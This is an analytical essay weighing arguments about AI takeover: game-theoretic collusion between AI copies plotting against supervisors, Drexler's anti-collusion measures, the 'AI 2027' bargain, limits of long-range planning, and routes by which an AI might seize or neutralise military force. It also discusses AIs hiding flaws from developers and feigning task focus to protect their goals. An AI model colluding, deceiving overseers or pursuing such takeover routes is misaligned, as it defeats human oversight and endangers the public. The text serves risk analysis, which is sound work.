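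Similarity also means that a trick that fools one copy will probably fool them all, and that a thousand copies reviewing a plan may overlook the same flaw. Some work is also hard to split up. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing their work, coordinating it and putting it together again. Under Amdahl's law, if 5 per cent of a project has to happen in sequence, adding copies can make it at most 20 times faster.

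### Whether copies share a goal

These advantages help a group whose members already share a goal, but identical copies of an AI don't necessarily share one. If training leaves an AI wanting a high score on whatever task it is doing, each copy will want a high score for itself, and their aims can conflict. Copies that all want the world to contain more of some particular thing do share a goal, because none of them cares which copy brings it about.

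A small example shows how much depends on this. Two copies of an AI, A and B, work under human supervision. Each must decide, without talking to the other, whether to join a plot against the supervisors or report it. The first number in each cell is A's reward and the second is B's.

| | B joins | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A reports** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both AIs join the plot, it succeeds and each gets a payoff of 3. If only one joins, the supervisors shut that AI down and reward the other. If both report the plot, they carry on much as before. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

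Suppose first that copies A and B each want only their own reward and treat the other's choice as fixed. If B joins, A gets 4 by reporting and 3 by joining. If B reports, A gets 1 by reporting and 0 by joining. A therefore does better by reporting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both report and get 1, although they would each have preferred the 3 they would get if both joined.

Now suppose both copies want the total to be as high as possible and don't care who gets it. The total is 6 if both join, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Each copy raises the total by joining, whatever the other does, so the plot goes ahead. Neither needs to trust the other's promises, because neither has anything to gain by betrayal.

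Even copies that each want only their own reward might cooperate, if each reasons that the other is running the same program on the same information and will almost certainly make the same choice. If *p* is the probability that B makes the same choice as A, then A expects 3*p* from joining and *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*, from reporting. Joining is better when *p* is above two thirds. Philosophers disagree about whether the copies should reason this way. On one view, A should report however similar they are, because A's choice can't cause B's. How a particular AI would reason depends on its training, and different tasks, instructions and memories would all lower *p*.

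If the supervisors raise the reward for exposing a plot from 4 to 18, selfish copies need to be 90 per cent sure of matching before joining is worthwhile. This does not deter copies that share a goal and don't value the reward. Repeated dealings would do little to help selfish copies cooperate. People often keep agreements because they expect to meet again, but an AI that its partner has betrayed to the supervisors may not get another turn.

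### Whether different AIs could trust each other

Several readers asked Karnofsky why separately built AIs would all have the same aims. He replied that this was outside the scope of his post, but that AIs with conflicting goals might still form a coalition if each expected to benefit, as people sometimes do. He added that he would feel extremely nervous if the AIs' failure to cooperate were the main thing preventing a catastrophe.

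Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, is more hopeful. In a 2022 essay, *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, he argued that people could use many very capable AIs without the AIs uniting against them. Collusion is easiest among a few similar parties who deal with one another repeatedly and can talk in private. Developers can make collusion harder by using systems with different designs, training and knowledge, giving them separate tasks and no memory of past dealings, and having them check one another's work. More intelligent systems aren't necessarily better at colluding, since they can also see what they would gain by exposing the others.

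A larger conspiracy is then harder to keep secret. If each member has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, a hundred members have about a 37 per cent chance of keeping the secret, and a thousand have almost none. But exact copies of a model may not act independently. A thousand of them in the same situation may all make the same choice, so that either all of them report the conspiracy or none do. Drexler's proposal therefore depends on real variety among the AIs, which the market may not supply. A few companies train the leading models, in similar ways and on much of the same text, and customers tend to choose whichever model is best.

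A different objection to Karnofsky, from one commenter, is that even AIs that wanted to cooperate would need some reason to trust each other. People who expect AIs to collude often assume that they could read each other's code or merge their aims. The commenter doubted that systems belonging to different owners would be open to one another, whereas each owner would certainly be inspecting its own. Any method AIs could use to establish trust would also help their overseers. If they plotted by email, a human could read the messages, or pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. So if AIs could easily trust each other, it would probably also be easier for people to check what AIs want.

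Karnofsky answered that nobody should take powerful methods of controlling AIs for granted. The commenter replied that the objection didn't depend on such methods, only on the two problems being linked. Others added that an AI much more intelligent than the inspection tools might evade them. One reader asked why people wouldn't use AI to improve the tools at the same pace.

The link the commenter describes seems real for AIs from different companies. An AI built by one company knows little about the inner workings of a rival company's AI, and much less than that AI's developers do. The objection is weaker for copies of the same model, which can predict each other from what they know of themselves and may not need to exchange messages that someone could intercept. If so, the most worrying group would be a very large number of copies of one system, with aims that concern the world rather than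 their own rewards.

### The deal in "AI 2027"

The scenario "AI 2027", which Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes collusion between AIs that are not copies of each other and do not share a goal. In Cotra's summary of the case in Planned Obsolescence, the American and Chinese militaries both come to depend on AI to defend themselves against each other's AI. If both systems are badly misaligned, they may cooperate to disempower both governments.

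The same reasoning leads countries to settle disputes without going to war. Suppose control of the world is worth 100 to each AI, a war between them would destroy 40 of that, and each has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 30 to each, while an equal split is worth 50. If one AI were stronger and had an 80 per cent chance of winning, fighting would be worth 48 to it and 12 to the other, and both would still do better with a split of 70 to 30. The AIs might also avoid war by serving their governments loyally, but that would leave humans in control and give neither AI what it wanted.

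This kind of deal avoids some of the difficulties of a general uprising, because only two parties have to agree and each already commands large forces. But every copy on each side must keep to the bargain, and the stronger AI could break its promise once the governments were out of the way. In the scenario's pessimistic ending, the two AIs address this by designing a joint successor. Both governments accept it as the guardian of a peace treaty, but it is really meant to pursue a compromise between the two AIs' aims.

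The scenario is a story, so it shows that such a bargain is coherent but not that it is likely. The AIs would have to discover that they were both disloyal, and an AI that approached its rival too early would give the rival's government a reason to attack or a chance to warn the other side. They would also need a great deal of human help. In the story, the two governments put the AIs in charge of their forces, then adopt the joint successor because they have been told it will keep the peace.

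## The view that long-range planning soon stops paying

Planning helps only as far ahead as the planner can tell what is likely to happen. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argued that even a machine can't see very far ahead in large human affairs. They expected AI to overtake people within a few decades at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science, and they assumed for the sake of argument an AI far better than any human across many fields. But they thought its advantage would be smallest in long-range strategy, which a takeover would need most.

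### Short-term and long-term AI

Barak and Edelman divide work by how soon someone can judge the result. People can evaluate a program or a scientific paper once it is finished. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Nobody can confidently assess the strategy of a company or a country until it has played out. Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if it takes planning on the scale of "take over the world and kill all the humans", measured in time, complexity and the number of people involved. By this standard, winning at chess and choosing shares to hold for a week are short-term goals. An AI with short-term goals can still act in the world, for instance by driving cars or trading.

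They argue that for humans to lose control, some powerful AI must have long-term goals, and in several key fields *only* AIs with long-term goals must be powerful. Otherwise, people facing a hostile AI with long-term goals would have AIs with short-term goals to write their code, design their machines and guard their networks. The contest is therefore between an AI with long-term goals and humans aided by AIs with short-term ones. Barak added in the online discussion that if the hostile AI planned no better than people do, the world would have one more deceitful power-seeker to deal with.

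They point out that most of the superpowers on Bostrom's list are the skills of engineers, scientists and middle managers rather than of leaders. They doubt that social manipulation would give an AI much of an edge, since great intelligence doesn't help much in getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. One commenter replied that a person is much better than another dog at getting the bone, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something it prefers.

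### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

Barak and Edelman imagine two ways a company could use AI to make strategy. An AI adviser would simulate the effects of decisions and make suggestions, leaving humans to decide. It could explain each suggestion in terms they understand, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive would choose a whole strategy that has no short explanation and works only if the company follows it to the end. They compare this to a chess program sacrificing its queen, where the only justification might be an enormous tree of possible moves and replies. The company's directors would therefore have to trust the AI blindly.

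Barak and Edelman see strong evidence that AI will be very useful for carrying out a strategy once someone has set it, and some reason to think it could advise on strategy. They see almost no evidence that plans like a queen sacrifice in chess, which accept a large immediate loss for a later advantage, succeed in the real world. In business, unlike in chess, a plan that depends on a long chain of moves and countermoves will fail when a competitor or customer does something unexpected. Good human executives sometimes act on gut feeling, but Barak and Edelman think this feeling is often about which measure to put first, such as market share over short-term profit.

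They also expect that an AI could explain much of what it discovers. In computer science, checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. Physicists took a long time to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it in a few terms.

Chess gives some reason to doubt that a human with an AI adviser would keep adding anything to what the AI could do alone. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman note in a footnote that there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would now add nothing. One commenter wondered how long a "human with AI advisor" would stay in charge before becoming an accessory to the AI. Another expected the human-led side to keep one advantage, because other people would trust it more readily.

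### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman reason that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, companies and countries would draw their leaders from the top thousandth of the population in that ability. They checked this against the army entrance test scores of Swedish men in various occupations. The tests use a nine-point scale, on which 5 is about average and each point is half a standard deviation.

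| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
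| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

Even the heads of the largest companies score, on average, less than one standard deviation above the mean, while the top thousandth begins at about three. Doctors score higher than these executives but earn a third as much.

Christiano called this the weakest point of the essay, and Edelman agreed that it might be. One reason for doubt is that chief executives' scores in the table rise with the size of the company. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, examined Swedish army data on 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, and in the top 5 per cent on a combination of cognitive ability, height and a psychologist's rating of qualities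 such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Higher scores went with higher pay all the way up the scale.

But some of their findings support Barak and Edelman. The three traits accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies receive. For every head of a large company, there were more than a hundred male managers who had a better combination of traits than the median head but never got such a job during the seven years. Adams and colleagues concluded that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient, and that whatever else makes a chief executive is hard to measure.

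Executives' average intelligence score can also be modest even if intelligence matters a great deal in their work. A board that wants someone clever, calm, persuasive and experienced in the industry will rarely find a person in the top thousandth on all four, so it compromises on each. We therefore cannot infer from the average how much better an executive would do if only their intelligence increased.

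The scores also cover only the human range, which may be much narrower than the range open to machines. Barak accepted that something new might happen far above the human range but saw no evidence that it would. He based his doubt on the theory of computation, in which a computer that passes a fairly low threshold of complexity can run any program, given enough memory and time. Beyond that threshold, its total resources are the limit. Barak and Edelman think humanity passed a similar threshold with language, and that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and had more earlier work to build on. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, replied that two computers able to run the same programs can still differ enormously in speed and efficiency. A machine that needed a tenth of the experience to learn the same lesson would have a large practical advantage,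 even if humans could learn it eventually.

### Why prediction has a horizon

Barak and Edelman's main reason for expecting diminishing returns is that the world is chaotic, in the sense that small differences now lead to large differences later. Suppose a forecaster's initial error is ε and errors grow exponentially at rate λ. After time *t* the error is ε*e*^(λ*t*). If the forecast is useful only while the error stays below some tolerable size Δ, it stops being useful at time *T*, when ε*e*^(λ*T*) = Δ. Solving for *T* gives the planning horizon:

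*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

Because of the logarithm, large improvements in precision extend the horizon only a little. If errors double every two days, measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds about 20 days, because 1,000 is roughly ten doublings, and measuring a million times more precisely adds about 40. To see a year further, the forecaster would have to reduce the initial error by a factor of about 10^55.

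Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, applied this reasoning to AI for the research group AI Impacts. They considered a mind with unlimited intelligence and computing power that is still bound by the laws of physics. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum uncertainty on its measurements, and in a chaotic system that uncertainty eventually grows until it affects things people can see. Weather simulations have steadily improved at forecasting a few days ahead, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for that place and time of year.

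Heninger (2023) calculated that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as a disk, and nobody can predict where the ball will go. At that rate, a player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict its path for only three or four bounces. A player a million times more precise could predict only about nine more.

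Some stories about superintelligence ignore this limit. Heninger and Johnson's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes one in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends as the AI intended. If conversations are chaotic in the way pinball is, no intelligence could plan that chain. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable in principle, which would make precise, long-term control of a person harder.

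A superintelligence could still often predict averages and frequencies in a chaotic system when it couldn't predict single events, much as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which. In some systems, though, even the averages change unpredictably. The formula gives a definite prediction horizon for pinball. Nobody has measured how fast errors grow in politics or war, so for a struggle over power it gives only a reason to expect that a horizon exists.

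### Plans with many steps

Long plans also fail because they contain more steps that can go wrong. If a plan has *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole plan succeeds with probability *p*^*n*:

| Chance that each step succeeds | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |

A plan that looks very safe at every step can therefore still be likely to fail overall. A better planner could make a large difference. In the table, cutting the failure rate per step from 5 to 1 per cent more than doubles the chance of completing 20 steps.

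These figures are for a planner that never changes its plan. Real planners check the result of each step and try something else if it failed. Suppose each of the 20 steps has a 95 per cent chance of success, and the planner can make one more attempt, equally likely to work, at any step that fails. Each step then succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time, and the whole plan succeeds 95 per cent of the time, up from 36 per cent without second attempts.

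Replanning helps less when a failure ends the plan. An AI planning a takeover could recover from a bad investment, but perhaps not from its developers discovering what it was doing. If one failure in five ends the plan and the AI can retry after the others as often as necessary, it completes the 20 steps about 81 per cent of the time. If half the failures end the plan, this falls to 59 per cent. So the risk in a long plan depends less on the number of steps than on how many of them could expose the AI. Involving more people would tend to increase that number, since each of them might report something odd.

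### A small lead may be enough

The strongest reply to the argument from chaos is that a planner competing with others only needs to see further ahead than they do. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay gave the example of an army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy. Something like this happened in June 1944, when Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel. The Germans, who had fewer observations from the Atlantic, expected the bad weather to continue, and Field Marshal Rommel was home in Germany when the landings began.

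The horizon formula supports both the original argument and this reply. If errors double every two days, seeing one extra day ahead takes only about 1.4 times the precision. Large leads in foresight are almost unattainable, but small ones take little extra precision, and how much a small lead helps depends on the contest. The Allies' extra day mattered because they also had thousands of ships ready.

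A reader of Barak and Edelman pointed out that an AI has to find only one elaborate strategy that works, so showing that most such strategies fail is not enough to rule out success. But the AI would also have to recognise the working strategy before trying it, and chaos makes that difficult.

Another commenter suggested that an AI with no advantage in long-range planning would instead choose a short plan that relied on whatever it did best, such as engineering. Yudkowsky's one-week scenario is a plan of this kind, so slow experiments are a bigger obstacle to it than chaos is.

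### Steering and robust plans

People routinely control things they cannot predict. A driver can stay on the road for hours because she corrects each small error before it grows, although she would leave it within seconds if she shut her eyes. In the weather-like example, if a planner measured and corrected every day, its error would grow by at most a factor of 1.4 between corrections. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a reply to the argument from chaos, gives the example of a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another. It can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration will hold it upright and make it predictable.

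But steering requires some means of acting on the system. Someone vibrating a pendulum has hold of it, while forecasters can only measure a storm. At the start of a takeover, people would hold most of the means of influencing events, including money, offices and armies, and the AI could use many of them only through those people. Steering also requires frequent corrections, which others may notice. It is therefore a good answer to the claim that an AI could not plan far ahead, but a weaker answer to the claim that it would need human help.

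Kosoy thought Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. The usual result, that all information about the starting point is eventually lost, holds for systems like the weather that are confined to a limited range of states. Wealth and technology are not confined on any relevant timescale. Economies have grown for centuries, and an agent that gains resources early can use them to gain more. Barak replied that one can separate the predictable part of such a trend from the noise, and that simple rules capture the predictable part about as well as complicated ones. Kosoy answered that fast processes influence slower ones, so a planner can start from the slow process it wants to change and work back to what it should do now.

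A planner can also choose plans that do not depend on a forecast. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter said that someone with a trustworthy AI would ask it for "plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". An untrustworthy AI could make such plans for itself. For example, it could acquire money and computing power and keep several options open, which would be useful in almost any future.

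Robust plans are usually simple, though, and humans can understand and copy simple plans. Barak similarly argued in the discussion that simple strategies often outlast complicated ones. If any competent strategist could write the best long-range plans, an AI would have to win by carrying them out better, through speed, numbers and coordination. Karnofsky's argument would still largely hold, because he never assumed that AIs would plan better than the most capable people.

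### How close humans are to the limit

Barak and Edelman's argument depends both on there being a planning horizon and on humans, with the help of short-term AI, already being fairly close to it. One commenter restated their view as the claim that even a computer the size of Jupiter could not run a company much better than a person does.

*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that if unpredictability made planning useless, humans could not plan either, yet they do. A defender can answer that humans have already found most of the patterns worth finding. But that would leave human foresight little room to improve, which few people expect. Weather forecasts, for example, kept improving for decades as computers and observations got better.

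This objection is stronger against the general argument from chaos than against Barak and Edelman, who accept that forecasting will improve and expect humans to share the benefit. Their position depends on whether humans can use the improved forecasts as quickly as an AI could. That seems reasonable to expect for decisions a company makes once a year, but much less so in a fast-moving crisis, where an AI could revise its plan many times during one meeting.

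### Whose side the short-term AI would be on

Christiano agreed with much of the essay, including that AI would probably be relatively best at short, well-defined tasks. He also doubted that an AI would outwit humanity with an incomprehensible master plan. He mainly disagreed about whether short-term AIs could be relied on to protect people. He argued that if AIs do most of the world's work, people will depend on some AIs to restrain others, and that these defenders may join the attack if misalignment is widespread.

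He described two ways this could happen even if developers wanted only short-term AI. Suppose a company rewards a programming AI for good results in the first hour after its code goes into use. The AI may learn to hide problems so that the results look good. When the company finds out, it trains the AI not to do this. The AI might learn to be honest, or it might learn to avoid only the cheating that someone would eventually discover. In the latter case, the company has taught it to care about the distant future. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40 per cent chance that something like this becomes a significant problem under the methods of the time. Another participant objected that cheating would hurt the companies using these AIs, so they would have a strong reason to fix it properly.

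An AI might instead acquire a long-term goal by accident during training. It would then have a reason to do well on every short task, to keep its developers from changing that goal. From the outside, it would look like an AI that cared only about the tasks. Christiano estimated about a 25 per cent chance that this would become a serious problem that resists simple fixes.

Barak and Edelman had anticipated part of this worry, arguing that a system trained to do well on each task separately has no reason to sacrifice one task for the sake of later ones. GPT-3, for example, learned to predict the next word of human text. It could have made its own output very easy to predict by repeating "blah" forever, with only a few bad predictions at the start, but it did not. This example shows that short-term training need not produce long-term goals, but not that it never will, and GPT-3 was much less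 capable than the systems Christiano had in mind.

Barak and Edelman also hoped that researchers could extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system without its goals. Christiano knew of no convincing example, and Edelman agreed that extracting them this way would probably be extremely hard.

Neither of Christiano's mechanisms requires an AI to be better than humans at long-range planning. He put the overall chance of an AI takeover at roughly 10 to 20 per cent, so he agreed with Barak and Edelman that a takeover probably wouldn't happen, but disagreed that it was safe to ignore the possibility.

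### What has changed since 2022

Some of the essay's premises are now out of date, most clearly its account of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good outcomes. Barak and Edelman wrote that this method had achieved "very limited success" outside games and other simple settings, and that the most exciting progress had come from other methods. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning on a large scale to train language models to reason about mathematics, write software and work as agents. Barak and Edelman described powerful AI as mainly a predictor of the next word, which no longer fits the leading systems.

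They also argued mathematically that reinforcement learning should struggle with long tasks. If each action has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of actions. With a 5 per cent chance of a dead end at each step, a system would finish a 1,000-step task about once in 10^22 attempts and would have almost nothing to learn from. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on how competent the system is when training starts. A model that has learned a great deal from human text might go wrong at only one step in a thousand, in which case it would finish about 37 per cent of the time, often enough to learn from.

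Another part of the argument, that long-range planning is hard to train, has held up better. Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answer within seconds or hours, and such work is short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense. Nobody can run a ten-year political strategy thousands of times from the same starting position and reward the attempts that succeed. Developers could use simulations, but a simulated society would be only as reliable as its model of how people behave. An AI might still become good at long-range strategy by applying skills it learned on shorter tasks. Christiano thought that most long-range planning relies on such skills anyway, since thinking about the next decade may take only an afternoon.

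In the discussion, one commenter offered to bet on whether AIs would be working mostly on their own for long periods by about 2026. Barak predicted that such systems would divide a long job into pieces that each made progress a human could understand, as a self-driving car would cross America one stretch of road at a time. He did not expect anyone to train the car by repeatedly sending it out from New York and rewarding it only when it reached Los Angeles. Agents now work unsupervised for many hours, and they commonly break large jobs into smaller ones, much as he predicted. But a plan made of understandable steps can still be harmful, because a person who checks each step may not see where they lead.

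## The view that armed force would stay in human hands

However good an AI's plan was, it would have to get past people with weapons. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who now researches AI policy at GovAI, thinks most takeover stories pass over this part too quickly. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he takes recent cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking companies seriously, but doubts that they are early signs of an AI overthrowing governments by force. For that to happen, an AI would have to want power, be able to defeat or deter armies, and face humans careless enough to let it. Steckler sees three routes, which an AI could combine:

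1. It could take control of weapons that armed forces already own, most likely drones and other systems that run on AI.
2. It could build its own weapons, in factories it had built or seized, or by persuading people to make them.
3. It could induce armed forces not to fight. It might threaten or talk round leaders who then order their troops to stand down, or control something so dangerous, such as a nuclear arsenal, that nobody dares resist.

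He accepts that an AI might overcome any one of the obstacles on these routes, but he thinks the worst outcomes are improbable because it would have to overcome so many.

### Taking over existing weapons

The United States has more than 2 million troops, some of them at about 750 bases abroad. They operate thousands of combat aircraft, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces and hundreds of warships. Steckler says this equipment is generally under guard, run by human crews and cut off from the internet. He was one of hundreds of company commanders and was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He thinks AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they had controlled the entire internet and power grid.

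Today's drones need people too. Someone has to switch on a small first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies by watching its camera feed. Crews load larger attack drones onto catapults. Steckler reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that every unmanned system in the war in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is recruiting more, although AI guidance for a drone now costs as little as $300.

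So before an AI could seize an army this way, the army would have to replace much of its equipment with machines that don't need crews. Steckler expects this to be slow. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the US nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. The US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. In 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme would deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most of these were one model that costs about $100,000, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

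This is good evidence against a sudden seizure of today's forces. It is weaker evidence that those forces could fight back effectively. A helicopter that no hacker can disable still needs fuel, spare parts and a crew with orders. An AI that controlled communications might leave hundreds of bases unsure whom to fight. It might also need only part of the army, as in a coup, provided the rest stayed out. But soldiers who stay out of a coup usually expect that they can live under the new government, and they would have less reason to expect that of an AI. Crewed aircraft that the AI could not ground would also seriously threaten it if it depended on a few large data centres.

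### Building new ones

An AI that made its own weapons would not need generals to change their minds, but it would need an industry. Steckler describes how hard this is even for the US government. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, while the United States has so far been unable to produce drones on a large scale and depends on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. A maker of unmanned ships told him that it competes with data-centre builders for engines, because the same production lines supply both. An AI that wanted more computers and more weapons would likewise have to choose between them.

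The physicist Kaveh (2026) makes a more general version of this objection in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. Kaveh complains that writers who predict human extinction assume a superintelligence would have thousands of easy ways to cause it, but spend only a few vague paragraphs explaining how. Many of those methods involve moving huge quantities of material around the world, which takes a long time, and preparing a global operation without anyone noticing.

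Small numbers of weapons can be produced much faster. In summer 2025 the American firm SpektreWorks, which may have had as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for an attack drone copied from a proven Iranian design, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. This suggests that a small organisation with money and a good design can arm itself quickly, though Steckler considers it unclear how far SpektreWorks could expand production.

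In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra considers it plausible that an AI company could rapidly develop weapons that threatened the US military if its AI were far ahead of its rivals' and it kept that AI to itself. In her example, the company's leaders are in charge, but a misaligned AI running the company's research could aim for the same thing. Whether this could happen rapidly depends on how long it takes to build factories and robots.

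### Getting soldiers to stand down

The third route is the only one that would leave large armies intact, and it consists almost entirely of influencing people. A leader has to order the troops to stand down, and the troops have to obey. Cooperation obtained by threats still counts here, so an AI that won by frightening a government would have won through human cooperation.

An AI with control of nuclear weapons would be the most frightening threat. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The article concedes that governments could change or ignore such rules, but argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision. The agreement also doesn't rule out an AI misleading the people who have that authority.

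People have sometimes resisted bad information from machines. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning that five American missiles were on their way. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and correctly treated it as a false alarm. In an interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, asks what an AI would have done in Petrov's place. An AI trying to mislead an officer would presumably make its warning more convincing than the one Petrov saw.

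### What armed forces have already handed over

Steckler cites a LessWrong post from August 2026, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, as a summary of the view he rejects. In it, Khursheed and Turner argue that states are already integrating AI into their forces. This is true, though so far the integration has gone much further in software than in weapons.

During the American campaign against Iran in 2026, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model to help choose targets through Palantir's Maven system. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the system produced and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An official quoted in Steckler's Carnegie paper said the military could once process fewer than 100 targets a day. Image-recognition software raised this to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000, or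 one every 17 seconds. At that rate, human approval is not much of a check unless many people share the work.

The military struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days, roughly 340 a day. It could process far more, so something other than target selection must have limited the pace, probably aircraft, crews and munitions, which AI has changed much less. Steckler adds that faster targeting did not bring strategic success in Iran or change how America fights.

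The Pentagon is trying to speed up its adoption of AI. A strategy released in January 2026 requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, and in May it increased the number of companies cleared to supply such models to its most secret networks from one to eight. GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, gained 1.5 million users in six months, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks. But many of these users may not have changed how they work. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) found little sign of a revolution in office work at the Pentagon. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its most important AI projects.

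Supervision has not kept up. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its weapons-testing office to cut its staff by nearly three quarters. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but leaves much room to decide what is appropriate. Steckler's third precondition, human carelessness, therefore looks easier to meet than the other two.

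In September 2026 CNN reported that an AI error had nearly caused a clash between the US and China. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that US forces had come close to attacking a Chinese ship that they believed was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* describes the planned action as an interception in the Middle East that spring. The error was an accident, and nothing suggests that the AI was trying to start a war. But the incident shows that people can control every weapon and still come close to using them because of an AI's error. A misaligned AI in the same position might be able to influence what an army does by deliberately misinforming the people who command it.

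### Cotra's argument from dependence

Cotra expects people to hand over much more, because they will have no good alternative. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, she argues, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software companies already need AI to find and fix flaws fast enough, because attackers can use AI to find them too. She thinks auditors may come to need AI to counter AI-assisted fraud, and police may need it to counter drones that can hunt down anyone anywhere. Eventually every country's military would depend wholly on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries.

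On this account, even a general who distrusts the AI may still put it in charge because an enemy has already done so. Scharre similarly says that militaries don't necessarily want to remove people from decisions, but that competition pushes them towards it. There is already some pressure of this kind in Ukraine, where jamming cuts the link between drones and their pilots. A drone that could navigate and choose targets by itself would not need the link. For now, many units get round jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which keeps a human in control.

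Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes how humans might hand over control of armed force. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a crewed fighter, replacing human wingmen who could have questioned an order. The next step is a lead drone that receives a broad instruction, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and divides the work among a swarm. Higher levels of command could follow, until one person at the top directed a wholly automated force. An order from a hacked or misaligned system near the top would then reach every weapon with no one in between able to refuse it. Torges points out that the danger begins well before full automation, because it depends on how few points of control command a decisive share of the force.

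Steckler's own research partly supports Cotra. He concludes that a total war with a country as strong as the United States would reduce most of the barriers to military AI. Ukraine used to take one or two years to test and approve a new unmanned system and can now do it in as little as two weeks. He expects some technical and industrial problems to remain however urgent the war, and retraining and reorganising the forces would still take time. His doubts about a rapid handover in peacetime are well supported, but slow procurement is a much weaker answer to Cotra's argument, which is about what happens "eventually".

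If militaries are slow to adopt AI, an AI would have fewer weapons to seize, but those militaries might be unable to defend themselves if an AI company or a hostile state built AI-run forces.

States could accept some dependence on AI and still limit the danger. Torges recommends borrowing from the control of nuclear weapons. Cryptographic checks can confirm that an order is genuine, and limits on how much of the force any one system can reach would keep a single failure from compromising all of it. Commanders have good reason to want both, since they protect commanders' own control. The limits seem more useful against a misaligned AI, which might already be in a position to issue genuine orders. Buying models from eight companies instead of one could also help contain a failure, but Cotra expects even rival countries to train their military AIs in broadly similar ways, so the models might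 go wrong together.

RAND warns that millions of civilian robots might also be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It thinks owners could reduce the risk by properly applying existing security practices, but that very capable AI combined with agile robots would need further work.

### Handing over weapons is also cooperation

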